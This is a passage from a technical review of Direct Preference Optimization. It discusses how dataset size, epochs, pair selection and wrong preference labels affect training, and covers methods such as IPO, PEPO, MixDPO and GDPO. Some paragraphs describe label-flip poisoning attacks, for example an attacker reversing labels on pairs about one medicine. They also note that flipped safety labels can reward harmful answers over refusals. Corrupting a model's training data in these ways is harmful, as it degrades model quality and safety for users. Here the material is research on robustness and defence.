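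These ranges are rough because a dataset's effect depends on which pairs it contains as well as how many. In theory, small datasets should also cause problems, because a single label per pair overstates how strong the preference is, and a fixed set of pairs leaves out nearly all the answers a model could write.

### One label overstates a preference

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2023) described the problem with single labels in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. Suppose 100 judges compare two answers and 80 prefer the first. The DPO loss over the 100 labels is lowest when σ(m) = 0.8, which gives a margin of log(0.8/0.2) = log 4, or about 1.39. A larger margin would reduce the loss on the 80 labels but increase it by more on the other 20.

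β then decides how far the model has to move to reach that margin. With β = 1, the probability of the first answer relative to the second must grow by a factor of 4. With β = 0.1 it must grow by a factor of 4¹⁰, or about a million.

Most preference datasets have only one label per pair, so the observed preference is 100%. The loss for such a pair has no minimum and keeps falling as the margin grows, from 0.007 at a margin of 5 to 0.00005 at a margin of 10. The ideal margin is infinite whatever the value of β, so the penalty for moving away from the reference model no longer sets a limit. The model reaches that margin only by giving the rejected answer a probability of zero. Azar's team argue that RLHF with a separate reward model partly avoids this, because a reward model seldom fits its labels perfectly and so gives finite rewards.

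Margins don't reach infinity in a real training run, because a pair almost stops changing the model once its margin is large. The pairs also train the same network, so each label affects what the model learns about similar pairs. If 50 prompts ask for similar advice and judges preferred the shorter answer in 40 of them, the labels act a little like 50 votes on one question, and the model should learn a moderate preference for short answers. But this averaging fails once the model starts to memorise individual pairs, which is easier when there are few of them and it trains on each one many times.

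### A finite target and its price

Azar's team proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO), which replaces DPO's loss with a squared error:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right],\qquad h=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

Here h is the difference between the two log-ratios, which is DPO's margin before it is multiplied by β. At β = 0.1 the target for h is 5, so training aims to multiply the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected one's by about 148, and no more. If several judges label the same pair and disagree, the reversed labels pull h towards −5, and the best value lies between −5 and 5. The table gives the ideal h under both losses at β = 0.1.

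| Judges who prefer the answer | Ideal h under DPO | Ideal h under IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 | 1 |
| 80% | 13.9 | 3 |
| 95% | 29.4 | 4.5 |
| 100% | infinite | 5 |

However, IPO penalises a model for preferring the chosen answer too strongly, even when that answer is far better. In the first DPO example, with log-ratios of +2 and −8, h was 10. IPO gives that pair a loss of (10 − 5)² = 25, the same as before training, and would push the log-ratios closer together. With one label per pair, a near-tie and an overwhelming preference also get the same target. The finite target doesn't prevent likelihood displacement either, since log-ratios of −5 and −10 meet it exactly.

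IPO's fixed target didn't improve accuracy in one maths test. In *PORT*, Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid (2024) tuned DPO and IPO separately on the same pairs of solution steps and got 58.9% on GSM8K with DPO and 56.4% with IPO. The difference is only about 1.3 standard errors, but it doesn't support the idea that plain DPO was badly overfitting there.

### Answers that no pair contains

Perfect labels wouldn't solve the coverage problem. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the dataset samples A 50% of the time, B 49% and C 1%. It will soon contain enough comparisons to show whether A is better than B, but too few involving C to judge it reliably, so one or two lucky labels could make C look like the best answer.

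Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, use a standard measure of this, the concentrability coefficient. For a model π* that one would like to match, and a distribution π_data from which the dataset's answers came, it is

$$C^{*}=\sum_{x}\nu(x)\sum_{a}\frac{\pi^{*}(a\mid x)^2}{\pi_{\mathrm{data}}(a\mid x)}$$

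where ν(x) is the probability of prompt x. A model that always writes A has a coefficient of 1/0.5 = 2, and one that always writes C has 1/0.01 = 100. For some methods, theorists can prove that the necessary number of pairs grows with the coefficient of the target model alone, which is 2 if A is the answer to learn. The known guarantees for DPO use the largest coefficient of any possible model. That is 100 here, so they call for 50 times as many pairs.

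The gap is much wider with real text, because a dataset contains only two of the vast number of possible answers to a prompt. This makes displacement harder to correct, since more passes over the same data can't directly lower the probability of an answer that isn't in any pair.

### An ensemble that distrusts disagreement

Barla's team respond with a method they call pessimistic ensemble-based preference optimisation (PEPO). It splits the preference pairs into L separate subsets and trains a small adapter on each one. At generation time, each answer gets the lowest probability that any of the L models gives it, and the method rescales the results so that they sum to 1. (The full formula first puts the models' scores on a common scale.)

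Here is an invented example with two models:

| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Lower of the two | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 45% | 45% | 69% |
| B | 40% | 10% | 10% | 15% |
| C | 10% | 45% | 10% | 15% |

Model 2 gives C as high a probability as A, perhaps because of one odd label in its subset. Model 1 wasn't trained on that label, so the label has little effect on the combined model. An answer keeps a high probability only if models trained on different data all give it one.

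Each adapter also trains with an altered DPO loss, which adds a positive number λ to the margin so that a smaller margin is enough. In the version that the proof uses, λ is large where a subset has few judgements, which corrects for the small number of labels per pair. An answer that won 4 of 5 comparisons gets a λ of 1.10, while one that won 80 of 100 gets 0.10.

PEPO's shortfall against any comparison model is guaranteed to shrink with the square root of C*/N, where N is the number of pairs and C* depends only on how well the data cover the comparison model. Unlike earlier methods with similar guarantees, PEPO doesn't require the developer to know where the data came from. That requirement is a problem for UltraFeedback, because its answers come partly from proprietary models such as GPT-4.

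But the proof covers only the tabular setting, which has a finite list of prompts and answers and treats each combination as a separate entry in a table. The error bound includes the number of prompts multiplied by the square of the number of answers. With 1,000 prompts and 100 possible answers to each, that product is 10 million, so the bound would require more than 10 million pairs, even before accounting for constants. The theorem would also require 67 models in the ensemble for 95% confidence, whereas the experiments used two or three. For language models, then, the theory supports the design but doesn't give a usable estimate of how many pairs are needed.

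The large experiments also use an approximation, taking the lowest probability at each token instead of the lowest probability of a whole answer, which requires generating candidates and rejecting many of them. The approximation was faster but scored below the exact method in a test on a Llama model. Even the faster version requires the developer to run several models and doesn't produce a single trained model that a later stage could build on.

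### How many passes over the data?

Barla's experiments are more useful as evidence about the number of epochs, or passes through the data. The team trained models of 7 to 34 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and, after every epoch, used AlpacaEval to compare each model with its starting point. With DPO, every model's win rate rose during the first few epochs and then dropped sharply. With PEPO, it rose and then levelled off if the ensemble was large enough. Splitting the data into too many subsets made the Zephyr and Mistral models worse because each adapter had too few preference pairs.

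Stopping early is a possible remedy, but it is hard to time because the epoch with the lowest loss on held-out pairs was not the one with the best answers. A developer therefore has to generate and judge answers at several checkpoints. When Barla's team compared PEPO with two other remedies, each at its best epoch, PEPO still performed best. It won 76.1% of comparisons against the starting Llama model, while DPO with an added SFT loss won 69.7%. The gap was wider on Mistral (87.2% against 72.4%).

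Many of the more stable DPO runs in the literature make only one or two passes over the preference data. This fits the overfitting argument, because a model that sees each pair once is unlikely to widen the margin between the two responses very much.

### How many different prompts?

Bernardelle and Demartini (2024), in *Optimizing LLMs with Direct Preferences*, varied the size of the dataset. They drew random subsets of 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the training pairs from each of three public datasets and from the three combined. They trained a separate copy of OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B on each subset, with three random seeds, which made 60 models. They scored each model by the percentage of MT-Bench questions on which it beat the original minus the percentage on which it lost.

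| Training data | Pairs, from 20% to 100% | Average improvement over the five sizes | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capybara (conversations) | 1,210 to 6,048 | 4.9 | 7.5 |
| Orca (questions and answers) | 2,064 to 10,320 | 3.9 | 8.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 10,176 to 50,880 | 7.6 | 8.3 |
| All three together | 13,450 to 67,248 | 15.4 | 19.1 |

More data generally helped, but not smoothly. On the pooled data, the average improvement fell markedly at 60% of the data before recovering, and two of the three runs followed each other closely while the third diverged. Bernardelle and Demartini conclude that the results depend on which pairs are sampled. That may be right, but MT-Bench is small, so chance in the scoring could produce much of the fluctuation. If half of its 160 comparisons are ties, a single score has a standard error of more than 5 points.

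The same noise makes it risky to rank the separate datasets. Capybara has about an eighth as many pairs as UltraFeedback, yet its best result is within a point of UltraFeedback's. The paper attributes this to Capybara's conversational prompts, but chance could explain it equally well. The pooled result is harder to attribute to chance, because adding the other two datasets doubled the average improvement even though UltraFeedback makes up three quarters of the pool. The variety of the prompts seems to have mattered more than their number.

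In other studies, the useful range was lower. Saeidi and colleagues, for example, got their best chat scores with between 1,000 and 10,000 pairs. But a small dataset isn't always enough for plain DPO. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained an SFT version of Llama-3-8B on Argilla-7k, a curated mix of about 7,000 pairs from several sources. The model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 3.7% to 2.9%, whereas training on about 61,000 UltraFeedback pairs raised it to 9.4%. The model may have trained too briefly on the smaller set. In batches of 128, one pass over 7,000 pairs takes about 55 steps, compared with nearly 480 for UltraFeedback.

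Most comparisons of dataset size also vary the amount of training, because when every run makes the same number of passes, a larger dataset gets more training steps. Bernardelle and Demartini's runs took about two hours on the smallest datasets and up to a day on the largest, so their results combine the effects of new information and longer training. A cleaner test would fix the number of steps and vary only the number of distinct preference pairs.

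Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that small datasets can work for reasoning, in *Decomposing the Delta*. They collected solutions to 16,500 maths problems from a strong and a weak model, used the strong model's solution as the chosen answer, and trained Nemotron-8B, a model that already reasons well. They then had a language model grade both solutions on five aspects of reasoning, such as whether each step follows from the last, and trained on only the 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000 pairs with the largest difference in grades.

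The best sets of 1,000 pairs raised accuracy by up to 2 points on easier maths benchmarks and 2.3 on harder ones. Gains on science and other technical questions were under a point. With 5,000 pairs, accuracy on the harder maths benchmarks was within 0.65 points of the 60% reached with all 16,500.

This shows that 11,500 of the pairs were nearly redundant, but not that the selection method was better than choosing pairs at random. The main comparison has no random set of 5,000 pairs, and one might have done just as well if the full dataset was far larger than necessary. To save some training steps, the judge graded each solution five times and averaged the results, which comes to at least 165,000 gradings. Someone who has to pay for the answers and the grading would save more by collecting fewer pairs in the first place.

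### More rejected answers for the same prompts

Enlarging a preference dataset by sampling more bad answers to existing prompts has had discouraging results so far, though it takes much less effort than writing new prompts.

Lahlou and colleagues' method can generate any number of rejected answers. They split the human-written solutions to GSM8K's 7,473 training problems into about 34,000 steps. The correct next step is the chosen answer, and the rejected answer is either that same step or one written by a weaker model, with the digits replaced at random in either case. After SFT on the correct steps, they ran DPO on Falcon2-11B with one rejected answer per step, then with three.

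| Source of rejected steps | GSM8K: one per step | Three per step |
|---|---|---|
| Random digits | 58.9 | 59.3 |
| Gemma-2B | 53.7 | 51.4 |
| Llama-7B | 56.1 | 54.5 |

The SFT model scored 55.4%. Tripling the random-digit pairs led to only five more correct answers out of 1,319 problems, and tripling the pairs from weaker models lowered the score by about two points. None of the three changes is much larger than one standard error, but they rule out a large benefit from tripling the data.

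(The random-digit result is interesting for another reason. The two steps in each pair differ only in their digits, and the single-token analysis warned that such pairs can lower the probability of shared text. Here each answer ends after one step, so there is little shared text after the digits to damage.)

*An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (Feng and Yang, 2026) tried much smaller datasets. Feng and Yang fine-tuned the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 to continue Shakespeare's sonnets from the first three lines. They then used the real continuation as the chosen answer and GPT-2's own attempts as the rejected answers. They scored the results with chrF, which measures how many short character sequences a text shares with the original.

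The score rose by 0.19 with 97 pairs from the sonnets used in SFT, and by 0.28 with 65 pairs from sonnets the model hadn't trained on. Keeping five rejected attempts for each of those 65 sonnets gave 325 pairs, but with these the model never improved on its starting score.

All of these changes are tiny. The score varied by about 0.28 between random seeds for the same model, and the test used only 12 sonnets. The loss printed in the paper also leaves out the reference model, so it isn't quite DPO. The study is weak evidence that augmentation does harm, and reasonable evidence that a few dozen pairs do almost nothing for a model of this size.

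In the iterative experiments on the larger Llama-2-70B-Chat, doubling the number of pairs from the same problems also raised GSM8K accuracy only slightly, from 73.1% to 74.8%. This is probably because each extra pair for a prompt repeats the same chosen answer or a close variant of it, so training keeps raising the probability of the same text without teaching the model anything about other prompts.

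### Why the worst answer makes a poor example

Developers can also use their samples to select pairs rather than to make more of them, by keeping only the best and worst of n answers to each prompt, as Meng's team did with n = 5. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) found in *Finding the Sweet Spot* that increasing n beyond a point gives a worse model, although a larger n should give a better chosen answer and a clearer contrast.

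The prompts came from UltraFeedback, and the reward model was ArmoRM. The number of pairs stayed the same, and only the number of samples used to build each pair changed. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 45.2% with 5 samples per prompt, 46.9% with 20, 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400. Training loss fell as the number of samples grew, so the model was learning the pairs better even as its win rate dropped beyond 20 samples.

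To find the cause, Xiao's team looked at how the scores for each prompt were distributed. The scores follow a roughly normal curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ (not the σ in the DPO loss). They trained separate models on pairs taken from different points on the curve. These are the results with 400 samples when the chosen answer was always the best one:

| Position of the rejected answer | AlpacaEval win rate |
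|---|---|
| Lowest of all 400 | 42.0 |
| μ − 2σ | 49.1 |
| μ − σ | 48.3 |
| μ | 48.2 |
| μ + σ | 42.3 |
| μ + 2σ | 28.4 |

The paper recommends using rejected answers at μ − 2σ, but the table shows that anything from average to fairly bad works about equally well. Results are poor only when the rejected answer is either the worst of hundreds or nearly as good as the chosen one. The pattern was similar, though less regular, across four starting models.

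Xiao's explanation is that the gap between the best and worst scores widens as the number of samples, n, grows, until the DPO loss saturates and the model learns nothing from the pair. The gap does grow, from about 2.3 standard deviations with 5 samples to nearly 6 with 400. But the DPO loss depends on the model's own margin, which starts at zero for every pair, and not on the reward model's scores. A more likely reason is that the worst of 400 answers is highly abnormal, such as broken text or a reply to a different question. The model can learn to tell it from a good answer without learning what makes ordinary answers better. Such an answer is also improbable to begin with, and the squeezing effect is strongest when training lowers the probability of an already improbable answer.

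The practical fix is to take the best answer from all n samples but the worst from only five. For a normal distribution, the lowest of five is on average only 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, not 2, but the plateau makes the difference unimportant. With this rule, results mostly improved up to 200 samples per prompt. However, taking 400 samples per prompt for all of UltraFeedback means generating and scoring about 25 million answers, and with that many samples, using a rejected answer at μ − 2σ gave only 4 points more than the ordinary procedure with five samples.

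Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which lost 14 to 19 points on GSM8K in the SimPO study, did not lose accuracy on it in Xiao's runs at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁷. It scored 75.1% before DPO and between 75.2% and 77.3% afterwards, regardless of the number of samples.

### Clear preferences or close ones?

The same table suggests leaving out pairs whose answers are almost equally good, and several teams have proposed selecting pairs by the difference in their scores. Pang and Zhu's team tested this on datasets of equal size. They split UltraFeedback into three levels according to the gap between the two answers' ratings, drew 5,000 random pairs from each level and trained Llama-3-8B on each sample with DPO. Models trained on pairs with larger gaps did better on AlpacaEval.

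The overfitting argument would predict this. A single label implies that 100% of judges would prefer the chosen answer, which is only slightly wrong if the true figure is 95%. If it is 55%, the ideal margin is only 0.2, but training on the label still pushes the margin towards infinity. Close pairs are also more likely to be mislabelled, so choosing pairs with a large gap removes some of the labelling errors too.

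However, discarding close pairs can waste useful data. About half of UltraFeedback's pairs have a rating gap below 1, and their chosen answers may be excellent. Pang and colleagues suggest MixDPO, which runs DPO on the clear pairs, from the largest gap to the smallest, and then SFT on the chosen answers of the close pairs. With 7,387 pairs counted as close, MixDPO gave Llama-3-8B a length-controlled win rate of 14.4%, compared with 9.4% for plain DPO and 8.9% for SelectiveDPO, which drops the difficult pairs.

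The gain did not extend to Arena-Hard, the technical benchmark, where the same model scored 16.6% with MixDPO and 20.4% with plain DPO. The result also depends heavily on the cutoff between clear and close pairs. The AlpacaEval score dropped to 6.5% when 18,653 pairs went to SFT, and to 3.8% with 30,653, about the same as before any preference training. A long SFT stage at the end seems to undo what DPO achieved.

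All of these methods choose among pairs that someone has already written and scored. Active selection would choose answers before they are labelled, asking judges only about those for which a label would be most informative. An ensemble like PEPO's offers a natural way to find these answers, since disagreement between its models indicates where their predictions are least certain. Barla's team raise this as an open question for methods that collect feedback during training, but they haven't tested it. Any such method would have to beat several random samples of the same size, because Bernardelle and Demartini's results differed so much from one random draw to the next.

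### Can weak answers teach a strong model?

Geng and colleagues (2025) proposed the delta learning hypothesis, which holds that the contrast between two answers matters most, so neither has to be very good. They found that preference training can improve a model even when both answers come from weaker models, as long as one is reliably better than the other. That would make preference data far cheaper, because two small models could produce it without experts or answer checks.

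Lee and colleagues tested the idea on reasoning. In one setting, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote every chosen solution and a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family wrote every rejected one, and nobody checked which solutions were right. DPO on these pairs improved Nemotron-8B about as much as DPO on checked correct and incorrect solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a far stronger model. SFT on the 7-billion-parameter model's solutions made Nemotron-8B worse, so the benefit came from the comparison rather than from imitating the chosen solutions.

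Lee's team then kept the 3-billion-parameter model for the rejected solutions and used increasingly capable models for the chosen ones. This widened the average gap between chosen and rejected solutions in how well each step followed from the last, from 0.96 to 2.08 on a five-point scale. Accuracy on maths, the subject of the training problems, barely changed, but scores on code and other technical subjects rose as the gap widened. The team suggest that Nemotron-8B was already too good at maths to improve much. This is plausible, but it means the result may not carry over to weaker models.

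A further experiment is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. The team took solutions to 3,500 problems from a single 4-billion-parameter model and built preference pairs covering all four combinations of correct and incorrect solutions. Maths accuracy was about 71.1% before DPO and between 71.9% and 73.0% after it. Accuracy rose most when a correct solution was preferred to an incorrect one, but it also rose when the chosen solution was wrong and the rejected one was right.

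Lee's team take this to mean that the quality of the reasoning matters more than the final answer. That explanation fits the result poorly, because solutions that end in the wrong answer should usually contain worse reasoning, so preferring them should do harm. Some of the gain may not come from the preference at all. Any DPO run on maths solutions could, for instance, change the length of the model's solutions or how it presents its answers. Training on the same pairs with randomly assigned labels would show how much of the improvement remains when there is no preference to learn.

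## What do wrong preference labels do to DPO?

The harm depends on how many labels are wrong and which ones. Random errors usually weaken DPO gradually at first, then quickly as the share of wrong labels nears half. Errors that follow a pattern can do far more damage. In one experiment, reversing 10% of the labels by a fixed rule made a small model write worse answers than it did before DPO. Wrong labels also gain influence as training goes on, so repeated passes over the same pairs increase the risk.

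### Four things called noise

The simplest wrong labels come from random slips, such as a labeller clicking on the wrong answer or a script swapping the two answers. Every pair is equally likely to be mislabelled, however obvious the right choice is.

Other errors cluster on certain pairs, usually hard ones. Xu, Ye and colleagues argue in *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) that long answers take more work to judge and so may be mislabelled more often. The Bradley-Terry model already allows for mistakes on close pairs, but not for a consistent bias, such as a scoring model's preference for long answers.

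Judges can disagree without either being wrong. If one person wants a two-line answer and another wants the full explanation, a 60–40 split accurately describes that pair. Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO* (a different team from the one behind Bounded-DPO), separate reversed labels from "ties", where the label carries little information because both answers are similarly good or similarly bad. When they replaced up to 30% of UltraFeedback's pairs with pairs of equal score, their method's lead over plain DPO on the same data grew from 8.3 to 18.5 points. This suggests that naming a winner in a tie harms plain DPO, though the growing lead doesn't show how much worse DPO itself became.

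Finally, someone may reverse labels on purpose. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) treats this as an attack on training. The overall flip rate is a poor measure of the danger because the attacker chooses which pairs to reverse. If 300 of 60,000 pairs concern one medicine, reversing 200 of those 300 changes 0.3% of the dataset but two thirds of the labels about that medicine.

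### How often do judges agree?

Nobody can measure an error rate without knowing the right labels, so most papers report how often two judges agree.

| Judges | Material | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT's trained labellers with one another | Answers to user prompts | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 with people | MT-Bench | Over 80% |
| PaLM 2-L with people | Plans for everyday tasks | 81.3% |
| Reward models with the reference labels | Summaries of Reddit posts | 73% to 79% |

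The first two rows come from the InstructGPT and MT-Bench studies described earlier. The third comes from *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024), in which a person and Google's PaLM 2-L model each judged 861 pairs of plans. The last comes from *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024), which collected results from earlier papers where reward models disagreed with the reference labels on 21.3% to 27% of pairs.

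Gao and colleagues concluded from such figures that 20% to 40% of the preference pairs in use are noisy. That probably overstates the share of mistakes. Some disagreement reflects taste, and where it reflects mistakes, two judges disagree more often than either of them is wrong. If each InstructGPT labeller independently mislabelled 16% of pairs, two of them would disagree on 2 × 0.16 × 0.84, or about 27%, which matches the measured figure.

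High agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Two judges who both favour long answers will agree on the same mistakes.

### With enough data, random flips weaken a preference

Suppose that a share p of careful judges prefer the first answer, and that each label then has a chance ε of flipping. The share of labels that favour the first answer is

$$p_{\text{obs}}=(1-\varepsilon)\,p+\varepsilon\,(1-p)$$

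With p = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, the share of labels favouring the first answer is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. Over many such labels, the DPO loss is lowest when σ(m) equals this share, which gives a margin m of log(0.74/0.26), or 1.05. Clean labels would give log(0.9/0.1), or 2.20, so a model trained to the ideal margin on the noisy labels still prefers the first answer, but by less than half as much.

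| Flip rate | 90% prefer the first answer: observed share | Ideal margin | 60% prefer it: observed share | Ideal margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.20 | 60% | 0.41 |
| 10% | 82% | 1.52 | 58% | 0.32 |
| 20% | 74% | 1.05 | 56% | 0.24 |
| 30% | 66% | 0.66 | 54% | 0.16 |
| 40% | 58% | 0.32 | 52% | 0.08 |

For the stronger preference, flipping 20% of the labels has the same effect on the ideal model as raising β from 0.1 to about 0.21. Either one roughly halves the change in log-probabilities that minimises the loss. The flips also make strong preferences harder to distinguish from weak ones, because they shrink large margins proportionally more than small ones.

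The ranking stays the same as long as fewer than half the labels flip, which is why *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) assumes a flip rate below one half. But an observed share of 74% is only 24 points above an even split, compared with 40 points for clean labels, so detecting the preference takes nearly three times as many labels.

The calculation changes if the errors cluster in certain kinds of pairs. Xu and colleagues use the same formula with a separate ε for each pair. Suppose labellers mislabel 60% of the pairs in which the better answer is much shorter, and no others. For those pairs, a true preference of 90% becomes an observed 42% and the ideal margin is −0.32, so DPO learns to rank the worse answer higher. If such pairs make up a sixth of the dataset, the overall flip rate is only 10%, but collecting more labels of the same kind reinforces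 the wrong ranking.

### Flipped pairs gain weight during training

The ideal margin describes where training should end with unlimited data. The gradient shows what happens on the way there.

Suppose the model has learned to rank the answers correctly by a margin of 2. A correctly labelled pair then has weight σ(−2), or 0.12. For a flipped pair, the same model appears to be wrong by 2, so its weight is σ(2), or 0.88. If 10% of the labels are flipped, their share of the total weight is

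$$\frac{0.1\times0.88}{0.1\times0.88+0.9\times0.12}\approx45\%$$

| Margin on the correct ranking | Weight of a clean pair | Weight of a flipped pair | Flipped pairs' share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 10% |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 23% |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 45% |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 69% |

The clean and flipped pairs balance at a margin of 2.20, which matches the ideal margin of log(0.9/0.1) for a unanimous preference with 10% flips. If all the pairs reflected exactly the same preference apart from the flipped labels, their gradients would cancel at that margin and training would stop.

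Because real pairs differ in prompt and wording, the model can also lower the loss by keeping the general ranking and learning each flipped pair as an exception. On the first pass, training on a flipped pair mostly works against what the model has learned from similar pairs. On later passes, the flipped pair gets a large weight each time, while the clean pairs hardly change the model any more. A small dataset makes this worse because it has fewer similar pairs to counteract each error.

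An unusually low training loss can be a sign of memorisation. In the example with a true preference of 90% and 20% flips, a model that had learned the preferences perfectly would have an average loss of about 0.57 on the recorded labels. It could get well below that only by learning which individual labels had flipped.

In *The Paradox of Preference*, Devanathan, Nathan and Kumar (2024) used DPO to train Zephyr-7B on a dataset with both human and GPT-4 Turbo labels, without adding errors of their own. The final training loss was 0.031 on the human labels and 0.018 on the GPT-4 Turbo labels. If even 5% of the human labels were unpredictable errors, a model that hadn't memorised them could not get its loss much below 0.20. Zephyr had therefore almost certainly memorised individual labels, including wrong ones.

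### What random flips did in experiments

In the most careful of these tests, Gao and colleagues fine-tuned T5-Large, a 770-million-parameter model, to summarise Reddit posts and to respond helpfully in dialogues. The model generated eight answers to each prompt, which the team randomly split into four pairs.

The team treated the scores of an 11-billion-parameter reward model as the truth, using them to determine the correct label for each pair and to judge whether the trained model's answers beat those of the SFT model. This let them set the share of wrong labels precisely, from 5% to 50%. They repeated each run with five to ten random seeds. They tested purely random flips and two kinds of error that fall mostly on pairs with similar scores. One drew each label from a Bradley-Terry model with extra randomness, and the other added random errors to the answers' scores.

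Below a flip rate of 30%, flipping another 10% of the labels lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The model still beat its SFT version more than half the time with 45% of the labels wrong, but did worse than that version when the labels were completely random.

The paper's abstract gives the most dramatic figure, a 30-point loss from ten more points of noise, which Xu's team repeat. That figure applies only near the point where the labels stop carrying any information. The ideal margins in the table above instead drop most with the first 10% of flips. The two patterns probably differ because a win rate depends only on which answer is better, not on by how much. A model that has moved clearly in the right direction can lose much of its margin and still win most comparisons.

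Results in *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization* look even milder. The team trained PaLM 2-XS on about 60,000 pairs of plans for everyday tasks and compared its plans with PaLM 2-L's:

| Random flips | DPO's win rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 83.2 |
| 10% | 83.0 |
| 20% | 81.5 |
| 30% | 79.6 |

Flipping 30% of the labels lowered DPO's win rate from 83.2% to 79.6%, a drop of less than two standard errors. The SFT model won 47.7% of the time, so DPO lost only about a tenth of its gain over SFT.

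The setup favoured DPO, though. PaLM 2-L both supplied the labels and judged the results, and each setting had only one training run. The team also picked whichever of the last four checkpoints PaLM 2-L rated best, which could hide damage that appears late in training. Each pair compared a person's plan with one from PaLM 2-L, so the model may have learned the same simple difference in style from thousands of labels. That is close to the large-data case, in which a majority of correct labels is enough.

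Devanathan's team found even less effect, but their test could hardly have detected one. When they reversed up to 75% of the labels, DPO's MT-Bench score changed from 6.99 to 6.98 with GPT-4 Turbo labels and from 6.72 to 6.58 with human labels. Training on mostly reversed preferences should clearly lower the score if those preferences matter to it. But the SFT model had scored 6.75, so DPO on clean labels had barely improved it with GPT-4 Turbo labels and had made it slightly worse with human ones. The experiment shows that training on these labels had very little effect on what MT-Bench measures.

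Wrong labels may do more harm in safety training. *CompassDPO* (2026) reports that plain DPO was "highly sensitive" when the team randomly flipped up to 30% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, a safety dataset. This may be because a flipped label in safety data can reward a harmful answer over a refusal, whereas in the planning task it usually rewarded a slightly worse plan.

Gao and colleagues found that increasing β failed to offset the noise and sometimes lowered the win rate further. The earlier calculation suggests that this is because random flips already shrink the change to the model that minimises the loss, and a larger β shrinks it again.

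Removing doubtful pairs helped only with errors on close pairs. Gao's team kept the pairs on which their reward model was at least 80% confident, which discarded more than half the data but still improved the results. Filtering did not help with random flips, which are as common among obvious pairs as among close ones. The filter also used the same reward model that defined the correct labels. A developer has no such model, and a filter with the same biases as the labels would keep many of the errors.

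### Errors that follow a pattern do more harm

Gao's team tested three types of noise, none of which contained a consistent bias, and concluded that the rate of noise matters more than its type. Xu and colleagues got very different results when they added a consistent bias.

They built a small classifier that scores each pair on features such as the answers' lengths, the probabilities the model assigns them and the gap between their implicit rewards. They then reversed the labels of every pair that scored above a cutoff. At a 10% flip rate, the labels were therefore wrong for nearly all pairs of one type and right for the rest. The team trained Pythia-1B on UltraFeedback and on HH_Golden, a dialogue dataset whose chosen and rejected answers differ clearly in style. "Accuracy" in the table is the share of clean test pairs that the trained model ranked correctly, and the win rate is against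 the SFT model.

| Labels reversed | UltraFeedback: accuracy | Win rate | HH_Golden: accuracy | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.2 | 67.0 | 98.9 | 87.0 |
| 10% | 61.8 | 60.1 | 93.5 | 34.1 |
| 20% | 58.6 | 56.4 | 83.5 | 30.0 |
| 30% | 55.4 | 64.7 | 73.3 | 21.1 |
| 40% | 51.9 | 64.4 | 58.6 | 26.9 |

On HH_Golden, accuracy roughly follows the share of labels the team did not change, as one would expect if the model had learned the errors as a rule and applied it to new pairs. Random flips at the same rates should have left most rankings intact.

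On HH_Golden, a model trained with 10% of the labels reversed still ranked 93.5% of test pairs correctly, but its own answers lost to the SFT model's about two thirds of the time. A developer who checked only the ranking accuracy would not have noticed that the answers had become worse.

The UltraFeedback results are harder to interpret because the win rate fell until 20% of the labels were wrong and then rose by eight points. With 1,000 test prompts, sampling error is only about 1.5 points, so something else must have changed, perhaps the length or style of the answers. The first row also isn't a directly comparable baseline, because the team trained that model on all 61,000 pairs and the others on about 42,000 pairs with clearer differences in score.

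Reversed labels also lowered the win rates of larger models. When the share of reversed UltraFeedback labels rose from 20% to 40%, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 62.9% to 56.1% and Mistral-7B from 45.8% to 35.4%. The main results don't include runs with clean labels for these two models, so the total drop is unknown.

The results of a simulation in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) are compatible with this. It measured how far each method's estimated parameters were from the true ones, relative to their size. Plain DPO's error was larger than the proposed method's by 0.25 with random flips but only by 0.14 when the flips depended on features of the pair. Because these gaps compare two methods, we can't tell from them which kind of flip hurt DPO more. The measure also penalises parameters that are too small even if they point in the right direction, and random flips shrink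 every preference without reversing it.

### Labels that record disagreement

A soft label records the probability, written p̂, that one answer is preferred to another, so it can distinguish a unanimous preference from a narrow one. If seven out of ten judges prefer the first answer, p̂ is 0.7. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* estimated p̂ with PaLM 2-L instead of human judges. The researchers asked the model which of two plans was better and compared the probabilities it gave to "(1)" and "(2)". They repeated this with the plans in the opposite order and took the average, since the order can influence the choice.

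The method, GDPO, multiplies the margin in the loss by a factor that depends on the soft label:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GDPO}}=-\log\sigma\left((2\hat p-1)\,m\right)$$

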